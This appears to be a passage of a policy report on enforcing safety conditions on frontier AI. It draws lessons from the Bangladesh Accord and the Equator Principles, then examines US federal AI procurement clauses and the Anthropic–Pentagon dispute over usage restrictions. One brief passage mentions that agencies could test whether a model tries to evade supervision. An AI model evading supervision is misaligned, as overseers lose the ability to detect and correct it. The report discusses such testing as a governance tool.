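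International engineering firms carried out the first inspections, and the Accord employed more than 100 engineers to revisit the factories every three or four months. By October 2016, inspectors had examined 1,551 factories, identified nearly 120,000 defects and confirmed repairs to more than 60,000. The programme had issued formal warnings or taken further steps against 472 suppliers and ended business with 41. Many repairs ran well behind schedule. These are the Accord's own statistics, but engineers had checked the repairs on site, and anyone could read each factory's reports. James and colleagues concluded that inspection backed by penalties can work if it has enough money and is open to scrutiny, which is evidence against Locke's doubts about deterrence.

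The unions also used their right to arbitrate. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records two cases they began in 2016 against fashion brands, whose names the tribunal kept confidential. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear both claims. Both brands settled within the next few months, before the hearing on whether they had broken the Accord. IndustriALL, one of the two union federations, says one brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories (at most about $13,000 per factory) and $300,000 to a fund supporting the unions' work. The unions had accused it of failing to make its factories fix hazards in time. Because both cases settled, no tribunal decided how much effort the Accord required of a brand.

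*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) compared garment workers with other workers before and after the Rana Plaza collapse, both in districts with most of the export factories and in other districts. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect, and wages rose by about 10%. An earlier working paper with the same title (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) used a different comparison group and found a smaller improvement in conditions, of 0.45 standard deviations, and a fall of about 20% in women's wages three years after the disaster. The improvement in conditions looks fairly reliable, but the effect on pay depends on the method. Both estimates also include the effects of a higher minimum wage and everything else that followed the collapse, so neither isolates the effect of the Accord.

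The 2020 paper reports that factories paid for most of the repairs themselves while buyers pressed them for lower prices, and that some factories raised production targets or closed. It also cites an estimate that 54% of Bangladesh's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered subcontractors, where experts believe conditions are worse. Inspectors probably had much more trouble reaching these subcontractors.

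Croucher, Houssart and colleagues (2018), in *Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord*, call the Accord's legal basis the crucial part of its success, though the same four authors also wrote the favourable evaluation of its inspections. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, also credits the binding terms, along with workers' share in running the programme and the duty to drop unsafe suppliers. Bair, Anner and Blasi (2020), in *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh*, found that the Accord achieved more on safety than the Sustainability Compact, a parallel initiative by the government of Bangladesh, the EU and the International Labour Organization.

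A more direct test would compare the Accord with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which mostly North American companies set up with similar aims but weaker obligations. If Alliance factories improved just as much, inspection and public attention may have mattered more than the threat of arbitration. A survey described by LSE Blogs found that 96% of workers in factories covered by either programme felt safe, but the published figure combines the two.

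### Project finance: better loan terms, uncertain effects on the ground

The Equator Principles are voluntary environmental and social rules for banks that finance large projects such as dams and mines. Ten banks launched them in 2003. *Global Banks the Environment and Human Rights* (Wright, 2011) explains that campaigners had criticised the banks for funding destructive projects, and that the banks based their rules on those of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm. A bank that adopts the principles promises not to lend to a project whose sponsor will not or cannot comply, according to WordDisk's encyclopedia entry *Equator Principles*. FIDH's *Private banks* reports that 117 institutions in 37 countries had joined by March 2021, and that the principles don't apply to general loans to companies.

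Borrowers had fairly few alternatives once the largest banks joined. Vandenbergh put the adopters' share of global project finance at 74% when only 41 banks had signed. The banks may also reward compliance. *The impact of equator principles on project loans* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) found that borrowers who dealt with adopting banks paid lower interest margins and attracted more lenders. A borrower that breaks the rules then risks losing the lower interest rate as well as the loan, which raises the expected penalty.

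There is also some evidence of enforcement. In their working paper *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, Amiram, Gavious and colleagues found that commercial loans from the largest US banks that adopted the principles had more environmental covenants, which the banks enforced by renegotiating or terminating loans. If that result holds up, the principles have influenced lending beyond the projects they formally cover. But cheaper loans and extra covenants don't show how many villages or rivers the banks protected.

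Critics say that little binds the banks themselves. *Banking on Sustainability* found that ABN AMRO, Barclays and Citigroup had all built the principles into their credit policies and staff training but differed in how fully they reported. It attributed the remaining weaknesses to the fact that the principles are voluntary self-regulation. *Banking on the equator* (2007) found that adopters were larger than other banks and used the principles to signal responsible conduct. Shareholders did not react badly when their banks announced that they were adopting the principles, perhaps because they expected the promise to cost little.

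A community harmed by a project cannot take an Equator bank to arbitration the way the unions took the clothing brands. Mapalo, writing for the *NYU Journal of Law & Business*, describes enforcement through public opinion instead. Some banks withdrew from financing the Dakota Access Pipeline after a public outcry over the risk to sacred Native American land, but the pipeline began operating in 2017.

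### What carries over to frontier AI

| | PCI DSS | Bangladesh Accord | Equator Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives for the recipient | Few to the card networks, more to any one bank | Buyers outside the Accord | Banks that have not adopted the principles |
| What the provider can inspect | Security controls | Walls, wiring and fire exits | A project's environmental and social effects |
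| Who monitors | The acquiring bank | Engineers working for the Accord | The lending bank |
| Penalty | Usually modest fines | Warnings, then loss of the signatories' business | Renegotiation or loss of the loan |
| Who outside the sale or loan can act | Nobody with a contractual right | Unions, through arbitration | Campaigners, through publicity |

The evidence of changed conduct is strongest for the Accord. Factories had few comparable customers, and inspectors could see the defects and answered to a body that the brands did not control. The programme could drop suppliers and did, and the unions could act if a brand ignored problems. Three cases cannot show which of these features mattered most, but PCI DSS suggests that having few substitutes is not enough when the enforcer depends on the company it supervises. The Equator banks may have done better because a lender loses its own money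 when a project fails, whereas stolen card data mostly harms other people.

Frontier AI differs from these cases mainly because its danger is harder to measure before it causes harm. An engineer can calculate the load on a concrete column and compare it with a building code that draws on many earlier failures. An evaluator can report what a model did in a set of tests, but has no comparable record for estimating how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example, the investor should enforce only if the chance of disaster exceeds 2%, the point at which the expected saving equals the $400 million cost of delay. Two competent evaluators could look at the same test results and estimate the risk at 0.1% and 10%, leaving the investor free to believe the figure that suited it.

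One response is to set conditions on conduct that an outsider can check. Vandenbergh cites Ronald Mitchell's finding that oil tanker owners largely ignored a treaty limit on discharging oil at sea but complied far more often with a rule requiring pollution-control equipment. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the equipment, and insurers could refuse to cover one that lacked it. A lender to an AI developer could similarly require outside tests, prompt incident reports and specified protections against theft of the model.

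Such terms would be easier to enforce than a promise that the model is safe. But engineers knew that the tanker equipment would reduce pollution, while nobody knows how much a given test reduces the risk from a frontier model. A developer could pass every required test and still release something dangerous, just as a shop can pass a card-security audit and leave its data exposed. The parties would need to revise the terms regularly as researchers learn which tests predict real failures.

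The small number of developers also makes termination, the heaviest penalty, hard to use. The Accord ended business with 41 suppliers, fewer than 3% of the number of factories it had inspected, and the brands could still buy shirts from the rest. A cloud company that cut off one frontier developer might lose tens of billions of dollars in future sales. Smaller penalties, such as a higher interest rate or a delayed instalment, would be more credible. The Accord's record of 472 escalations suggests that most of its enforcement happened without termination.

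Speed also matters more for AI. The unions' cases took more than a year to settle, and in that time a developer could release several new models. Arbitrators could award damages afterwards, but they could not recall a model whose files had already spread. A lender or cloud company that wanted to prevent a dangerous release would need the right to suspend payment or service as soon as an independent evaluator reported a breach, with any dispute resolved later.

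## How government purchasing turns preferences into requirements

The US government, a very large customer, already has a right of this kind. Since 19 October 2026, agencies that buy a language model under a new clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) have been able to suspend their use of the model at any time. GSA negotiates contracts that the rest of the government buys through, so a term it adopts can reach many agencies and suppliers at once. GSA drafted the clause, took two rounds of comments and put it into force in a little over seven months, without a vote in Congress.

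In procurement, public bodies buy under rules about how they choose suppliers and what contracts must contain. Tillipman describes three ways a government preference can become a requirement for suppliers: Congress can pass a law, officials can turn an executive policy into contract clauses, or officials can impose the preference through their choices in individual tenders.

### A purchasing law

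Tillipman's model for the first route is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act. Congress strengthened it in 1998 to make federal agencies buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and the requirement became enforceable in June 2001. For example, a company selling document software to an agency then had to record how well its product worked with programs that read text aloud to blind users.

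Section 508 doesn't regulate private sales, but according to Tillipman, other public bodies and large companies began to ask for the same record, and suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. The size of this effect is uncertain because she gives no figures and other disability laws also pushed companies to make their products accessible.

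A government purchasing rule about how frontier models are trained is probably more likely to spread to commercial products than a rule about filters. A developer can give the government different filters, instructions or data storage without changing the model it sells to everyone else, but training a second frontier model from scratch would cost far more. Congress has not yet made either kind of rule for frontier models.

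### Executive policy that becomes a clause

The second route starts when the president sets a policy by executive order. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to apply it, and procurement officials write it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal purchasing rulebook, or into an agency's own supplement. They can act faster through a deviation, which departs from the usual rules for a class of contracts and can take effect before formal rulemaking. In guidance from July, GSA (2026) said its deviations may add wording that an executive order or OMB memorandum requires.

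A separate clause, FAR 52.222-90, shows how quickly a preference can become a requirement. It obliges contractors to supply reports and open their books and records. GSA told its contracting staff to use the clause while the council that maintains the FAR was still seeking OMB's clearance to collect the information.

Older programmes took much longer to become law. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began with an OMB memorandum in December 2011. The programme lets agencies rely on a shared security assessment of a cloud service instead of each repeating the work. Suppliers soon needed it in practice to sell cloud services to the government, but Congress didn't write it into law until December 2022.

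The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took longer still. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on how to handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon announced the scheme in 2019, after years of relying largely on contractors to assess their own security, and began to phase it into contracts in November 2025. Tillipman notes that pressure from contractors narrowed and delayed the scheme.

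She concludes from these programmes that federal risk frameworks often turn into requirements, even when they start as guidance. The programmes show that this can happen, but not how often, because she chose examples that became requirements. Estimating the frequency would also require counting the frameworks that stayed voluntary or disappeared. The long delays are another problem for governing frontier AI this way, since a developer can release many generations of models in 11 years.

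### Choices in individual tenders

The third route requires no new rule. When an agency invites bids, its staff decide what to ask for and how to score the responses. They can make participation in a government safety evaluation a condition of eligibility (a "floor") or an optional feature that improves a bidder's score (a "discriminator").

Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and gives five points to any developer that has let the government test its model before release. Developer A scores 82 without the test. Developer B scores 80 on everything else, gains the five points and wins with 85. A broke no rule and can bid again on the same terms, but it now knows that declining the test can lose it a contract. Once most serious bidders take part, the agency can make the test compulsory and lose very little competition. Tillipman thinks discriminators like this one are often more powerful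 than floors at first, because they change what companies do before anyone announces a mandate.

Officials also have discretion when they judge whether a bidder is capable and reliable, which they must do before awarding a contract. They could take participation into account where it bears on security or performance. Unsuccessful bidders can challenge a tender's published criteria, but they would find it much harder to challenge a general impression that the government likes cooperative suppliers.

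Officials can state a preference publicly before any contract clause exists. In August 2025, GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that a senior GSA official said in the announcement that the agency was looking for truthful models free of "ideological bias". GSA's first draft clause on the subject followed seven months later.

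### How requirements reach other companies

Many federal contractors sell AI systems that run on another company's model. Some clauses therefore include a flow-down, a term that a contractor must pass on to its subcontractors and suppliers. The Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" flows down to subcontractors at every tier. The department instructs its contracting officers to warn that a contractor may lose its contract for breaking the clause.

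A contractor has a reason to pass requirements on to its suppliers even when no clause demands it. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that makes a false claim for payment knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and it lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. Suppose a software company sells an agency a $10 million system and certifies that nobody will train a model on the agency's data. If the company ignored clear signs that its model supplier was doing so, and a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, the company could owe $30 million plus penalties. It will therefore want the supplier to make the same promise in writing.

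In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement about compliance creates liability under the False Claims Act only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. The Energy Department calls compliance with its AI principles "material", which would help it in such a case, but the court also held that the government's label doesn't settle the matter. If officials knew about a breach and kept paying, the contractor would have a good argument that the breach wasn't material.

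### The June 2026 order on frontier models

All three routes could apply to the executive order of 2 June. The order directs officials to develop classified benchmarks for deciding when a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects national-security systems, makes that decision after consulting other officials. The order gives the government 30 days of early access to a covered model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The developer may help choose the trusted partners that receive the model after the government.

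The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so it gives no official the power to forbid a release. Tillipman's argument depends on the fact that an agency can still prefer to buy from participating developers without forbidding anything. The order also links the designation to distribution by directing CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help other agencies and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

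A covered designation means a model has crossed a risk threshold, so it isn't a certificate of safety. Tillipman expects nervous buyers to treat participation as a credential anyway. GSA already relies to some extent on outside evaluators. In March it signed an agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to support evaluations for USAi, the platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI.

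The order gave officials only until 2 July to create a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and until 1 August to finish the benchmarking process and the voluntary framework. The framework was still unpublished in early September. Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders can't easily check whether the NSA had finished its part. The secrecy raises accountability problems. It would also make it hard for an agency to make participation in the framework a minimum requirement in an open tender, since bidders can't read what they would be joining.

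A presidential memorandum on national security, NSPM-11, followed within days and went further than stating a preference. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts in which such a company is only a subcontractor, so a developer could also lose business it gets through other contractors. The test is consistency with those policies rather than safety, and a government could use the same power against a developer that refuses a lawful military use on safety grounds.

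### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA's clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is the clearest example of a policy becoming contract language. It went through three versions in 2026. GSA released the first on 6 March under the title *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published a second for comment on 17 June and issued the final text on 28 September.

GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether a deviation or formal rulemaking would follow. GSA chose the deviation first. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule, and that officials may also add it to existing contracts.

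| Subject | March draft | June draft | September final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Purchases where a language model is a "material feature" and takes in or produces government data |
| Training on government data | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited unless the contract expressly allows it |
| Security incidents | Notice within 72 hours | Notice within 72 hours, including for incidents at third parties | Notice within 72 hours if the incident affects the model and may affect government data |
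| Human oversight | A way to intervene, and a summary of the system's steps | Largely unchanged | "Commercially reasonable means" to intervene, and a summary of recorded steps |
| Testing | Government may run its own benchmarks | Same, but it must disclose them if it penalises a contractor for bias | Government may run automated assessments |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
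| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI principles" | A duty to ensure compliance | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Maximise use of US-controlled models | Same general approach |

The final clause covers far fewer contracts than the March draft. Mondaq (2026) explains that the clause drops out automatically when the supplier uses a language model only for its own back-office work, or when the model is incidental to what the government is buying. It would usually cover a company that sells an agency a chatbot, but not a consultancy that uses one to tidy its internal notes.

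The notice requirement also became narrower. A contractor must report a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it and send daily updates until it resolves the incident. Under the final clause, a report already made through FedRAMP or to CISA can satisfy this requirement if it contains substantially the same information and also goes to the contracting officer. The contractor must separately report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours of actually learning of it.

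GSA's final wording on human oversight requires less than its March draft did. The draft would have required an AI system to record how it chose between models, with reasons, and to give full sources for the material it retrieved. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the final clause requires a summary of the steps that a system records and expressly does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. An official could use the summary to see that an AI agent had searched three databases before drafting a letter, but it might not show why the agent ignored one of them.

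Suppliers had a lot of influence over these changes. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had serious objections to the June draft, including to its "unbiased AI" terms and its possible exclusion of open-source AI. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed a narrower licence and stronger protection for contractors' intellectual property, but said it was unworkable to pass the clause's requirements down to developers of open-weight models. These developers publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download, so they may not know that a federal contractor is using them.

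GSA accepted much of this criticism. Nvidia had argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. A contractor that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may therefore have no data-handling obligations to pass on to the model's developer. The terms on foreign control, by contrast, exempt fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the parameters, but not models released with parameters alone.

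### Whether the "any lawful purpose" licence survived

The March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". An agency could have demanded that the system carry out a lawful kind of surveillance even if the developer's acceptable use policy, its list of what customers may not do, banned it.

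The same draft added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training. Developers train some refusals into the weights and add others through separate filters or instructions that operate when somebody uses the model. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) concludes that the draft would have limited the second kind of refusal, except where the law required it. Few laws specify which questions developers must block, so most filters would probably have counted as discretionary, including some that protect against serious misuse.

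GSA dropped both terms in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The replacement is an irrevocable licence "strictly limited" to the purposes and scope of work in the contract, as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The licence covers only the model's commercially available features unless the parties specify otherwise. A developer could reasonably argue that the filters on its commercial product are part of what the government has bought.

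The broad licence almost certainly did not return in September. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a licence to use the model, and Mondaq lists three changes to the intellectual-property terms since June, none of which widens that licence. The final clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms, including its acceptable use policy, where they conflict. Conflicts with that policy should be less common under a licence for specified work than under one for any lawful use.

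GSA's retreat doesn't bind every agency. The Pentagon writes many of its own contracts, and in January it told its officials to seek "any lawful use" terms. The clause also wouldn't stop another agency from describing the work so broadly that the limits had little effect.

### Terms that protect data and terms that affect models

Most of the clause protects the buyer's information. Suppliers must keep government data separate from other customers' data, use it only for permitted purposes and delete it at the end of the contract. They must generally store and process it on agreed premises or in services authorised under FedRAMP, an older purchasing standard. They must also let an agency export its data in a usable format so that the agency can switch suppliers.

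A developer can meet all of these terms without changing how it trains its main model. Even the ban on training with government data removes only one possible source of training material. Legal 500 reports that the deletion rule covers the weights of a version fine-tuned for the government, but a supplier that deletes this version still has its original model.

The terms on accuracy and bias come closest to regulating development. They stem from a July 2025 executive order on "woke AI", which directed agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The June draft would have prohibited contractors from deliberately introducing partisan judgments through the choice of training data, fine-tuning or instructions to the model. Pullin and colleagues note that this draft was also stricter than the March version, because contractors could no longer defend themselves by showing they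 had made commercial efforts to comply.

The September clause replaced this with a duty to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model for accuracy and objectivity. The duty still covers training, but a developer can probably meet it with work it already does to make its models accurate. It would also be harder to prove that a certification was false, because the contractor promises only reasonable efforts, not a particular result.

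The government still has some discretion. It may assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors must provide their documentation and testing methods for the old principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the accuracy duty to put political pressure on a supplier, though he considers the final text much less open to abuse than the drafts. Tillipman welcomed the change and said it reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the original requirement was.

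The government may also test models for "safety" and other factors of its own choosing. An agency could check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or tries to evade supervision, and could then suspend it, though only for the agency's own staff. But the clause doesn't require such a test, set a maximum level of danger or delay a model's release until the test is complete.

Rules about changes to a model could affect the timing of updates. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a language model. It has seven days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes a model less truthful. The second rule could be one of the most useful parts of the clause for a buyer, because it may reveal that a developer has relaxed its protections. But it doesn't give the buyer a veto, and the notice may arrive after the change.

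The contractor may not know about the change either. Many contractors buy access to a model from a developer or cloud company and can't see how it works. Legal 500 advises them to write a duty to share information into their supplier agreements, because they remain responsible for compliance even when they don't control the model. A small contractor is likely to have little leverage to get such a promise from a frontier developer. The developer may agree only if it wants federal sales overall or if several large contractors ask for the same term.

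Contractors must also disclose whether a model has been modified to meet foreign government requirements. This could include changes made to comply with the EU's AI Act. Disclosure alone wouldn't prevent those changes, but a developer that expected officials to disapprove might leave them out of the version it sells to US agencies.

### What purchasing has changed so far

The best-documented effect of purchasing requirements is on how developers sell to federal agencies. FedRAMP approval can take a long time, so OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services while they waited for their own approval. The requirement gave two of their largest suppliers another source of leverage over them, but it didn't require either developer to build a different model.

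The GSA clause has also changed the terms for developers and resellers selling to agencies, particularly on incident reports and data. The change may be small in practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic already say that they don't train on business customers' data by default. The clause is also new. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives 6 November as the planned date for adding it to the Multiple Award Schedule, through which agencies buy ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

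Evidence about pre-release testing is harder to interpret. Within days of the June order, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to its covered models, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to government testing in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by May 2026. The testing began before both the order and the GSA clause, so neither can have caused it. The hope of federal contracts may have encouraged the companies, but they may also have had other motives.

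Neither Tillipman nor the lawyers and journalists who followed the GSA clause identify a developer that changed how it trained a model, withheld a capability or postponed a release to satisfy a purchasing term. They mostly document companies influencing the government's terms. Companies helped cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, and GSA received more than 75 comments on its June draft before it relaxed the terms that came closest to regulating training.

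Tillipman's forecast could still prove right if agencies start to reward participation in the NSA's process. Even then, it would be hard to show that purchasing had affected frontier development, because researchers would need to compare the models developers sell to the government with the ones they sell to everyone else. Purchasing would change the technology for all of a developer's users if the developer retrained its main model to meet a federal contract term, but only for government staff if it supplied a separate version with different filters.

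## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over use restrictions

When the dispute began, Anthropic was already selling the military Claude Gov, a separate version of its models built for national-security customers. Its usage policy allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and kills its targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted both bans removed. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors.

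### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin ruled for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the facts in her chronology.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The department also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The two bans applied throughout this period, and the Pentagon recorded no concern that Anthropic might be a supply-chain risk.

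That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged arguments and draft contract language by email.

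Defence secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026, in the memo that ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, so the department would also object to a model that refuses lawful requests.

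Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

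The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". A literal reading of this would have barred a boot manufacturer with an army contract from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The Treasury, the State Department and others began cutting off access within days.

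Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March, which Michael had justified in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. They didn't reach one, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

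### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government's central argument is that decisions about the use of force should be made by people who are accountable to the public. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts can hear complaints about both, but nobody elects the executives of an AI company. On this view, if surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, Congress should change it, and a supplier should not use its terms of service to do so.

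The practical argument, which is just as serious, is that an officer using a model to track incoming missiles cannot stop to ask whether a software company approves. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the broadest version of the argument: a vendor that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

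Testing may not remove that risk, because nobody can fully predict how a frontier model will behave. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He defended the weapons ban on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough for that use and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For instance, a model could turn scattered records about millions of people into individual profiles at very little cost.

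The government's argument seems weaker against the weapons ban than against the surveillance ban. A manufacturer often knows best where its product fails, and buyers routinely accept limits based on that knowledge. The surveillance ban depends partly on a view of what the law ought to be, the sort of judgment the government says belongs to Congress. Even so, that ban covered only Anthropic's own product, and the Pentagon could buy another.

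The word "veto" also overstates what Anthropic could do. Lin found that the usage policy for military work was a purely contractual limit. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it might never find out if an officer used Claude for a banned purpose. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Most of its influence came during training, when it shaped what the model would refuse to do.

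### Why the type of agreement matters

A supplier's rights against the government depend heavily on how the government bought the product. Tillipman explains the main routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. When an agency buys commercial software under the standard procurement rules, it starts from the vendor's ordinary terms, including any acceptable use policy. The agency can ask for broader rights, but the vendor must agree and may want more money. Restrictions like Anthropic's are therefore not unusual in federal contracts.

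Use restrictions are harder to enforce than to obtain. If a dispute arises under a standard contract, the supplier usually has to keep fulfilling the contract and claim compensation later through a statutory process. If an agency used a model for surveillance that the contract bans, the developer might win damages two years later, but the surveillance would already have happened. The government can also end a standard contract whenever it chooses.

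Anthropic's deal, worth up to $200 million, was an other transaction agreement, which falls outside the standard procurement rules and leaves most terms to negotiation. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements of the same kind in 2025, with the same ceiling. The statutory process for contract disputes doesn't apply to these agreements, so each side has only the remedies it negotiated. A developer in a strong bargaining position could secure the right to suspend service while an arbitrator considers a suspected breach, while one in a weak position might have no useful remedy. Outsiders can't tell what remedies a developer has unless somebody publishes the agreement.

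The military also had access to Claude through integrators, companies that build other firms' models into their own systems. Palantir, for example, offered Claude on classified networks inside its Maven Smart System. In such an arrangement, the developer has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has a separate contract with the Pentagon. If officers broke Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic's most direct claim would probably be against the integrator, which had not chosen the use and would risk its own government business by stopping it.

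Hegseth's memo makes the integrator's position harder because it covers any contract through which the department obtains AI services. An integrator that promised the Pentagon any lawful use of Claude, and promised Anthropic that nobody would use it for mass surveillance, could be unable to keep both promises.

### OpenAI's wording and the government's power to interpret it

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It claimed to have secured the two restrictions that Anthropic wanted while accepting the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had rejected. But Anthropic wanted to prohibit certain uses even where the government considered them lawful, whereas OpenAI's published terms mostly define the forbidden uses by pointing to existing law and Pentagon policy.

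In a hypothetical case, the Pentagon buys phone-location records from a data broker and asks a model to profile everyone who attended protests in ten cities, and its lawyers conclude that no law forbids this. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could still call the project mass surveillance and claim a breach, because lawfulness would be no defence. Under terms like OpenAI's, the project would probably be allowed unless a court disagreed with the lawyers.

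A supplier might stretch a vague phrase such as "mass surveillance" to cover an operation it dislikes, and commanders could not be sure in advance what it would allow. A limit tied to the law gives them more certainty, but it can weaken if government lawyers reinterpret the law.

OpenAI's original language barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The government could argue that monitoring under any rules is constrained and therefore allowed. It is also unclear whether records that are for sale count as "private information."

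OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon drew a quick backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. By 2 March Altman had announced an amendment. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws", lists several such laws, and provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

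The amended sentence is stronger than the original because it drops "unconstrained". But its opening phrase is ambiguous. It could give the reason for the ban, which is that the law protects Americans from domestic surveillance. It could also limit the ban, so that surveillance consistent with those laws remains allowed. Tillipman thinks the structure of the published terms favours the second reading, under which the Pentagon interprets the laws.

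The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. An analyst might ask the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and receive a list that includes 400 Americans. The Pentagon could say it intended to investigate the foreigner and that the Americans' details were incidental. If the analyst then asked for more about each of the 400, it would be harder to deny an intent to surveil Americans. A definition of domestic surveillance that covered foreseeable results, or a rule requiring officials to isolate and delete such details, would close much of this loophole, but OpenAI has published neither.

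OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits. This could matter a lot for autonomous weapons, where the main rule is a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite. The published text cites the directive's 25 January 2023 version, which gives the claim some support, but wording elsewhere in the agreement could make the reference follow later versions.

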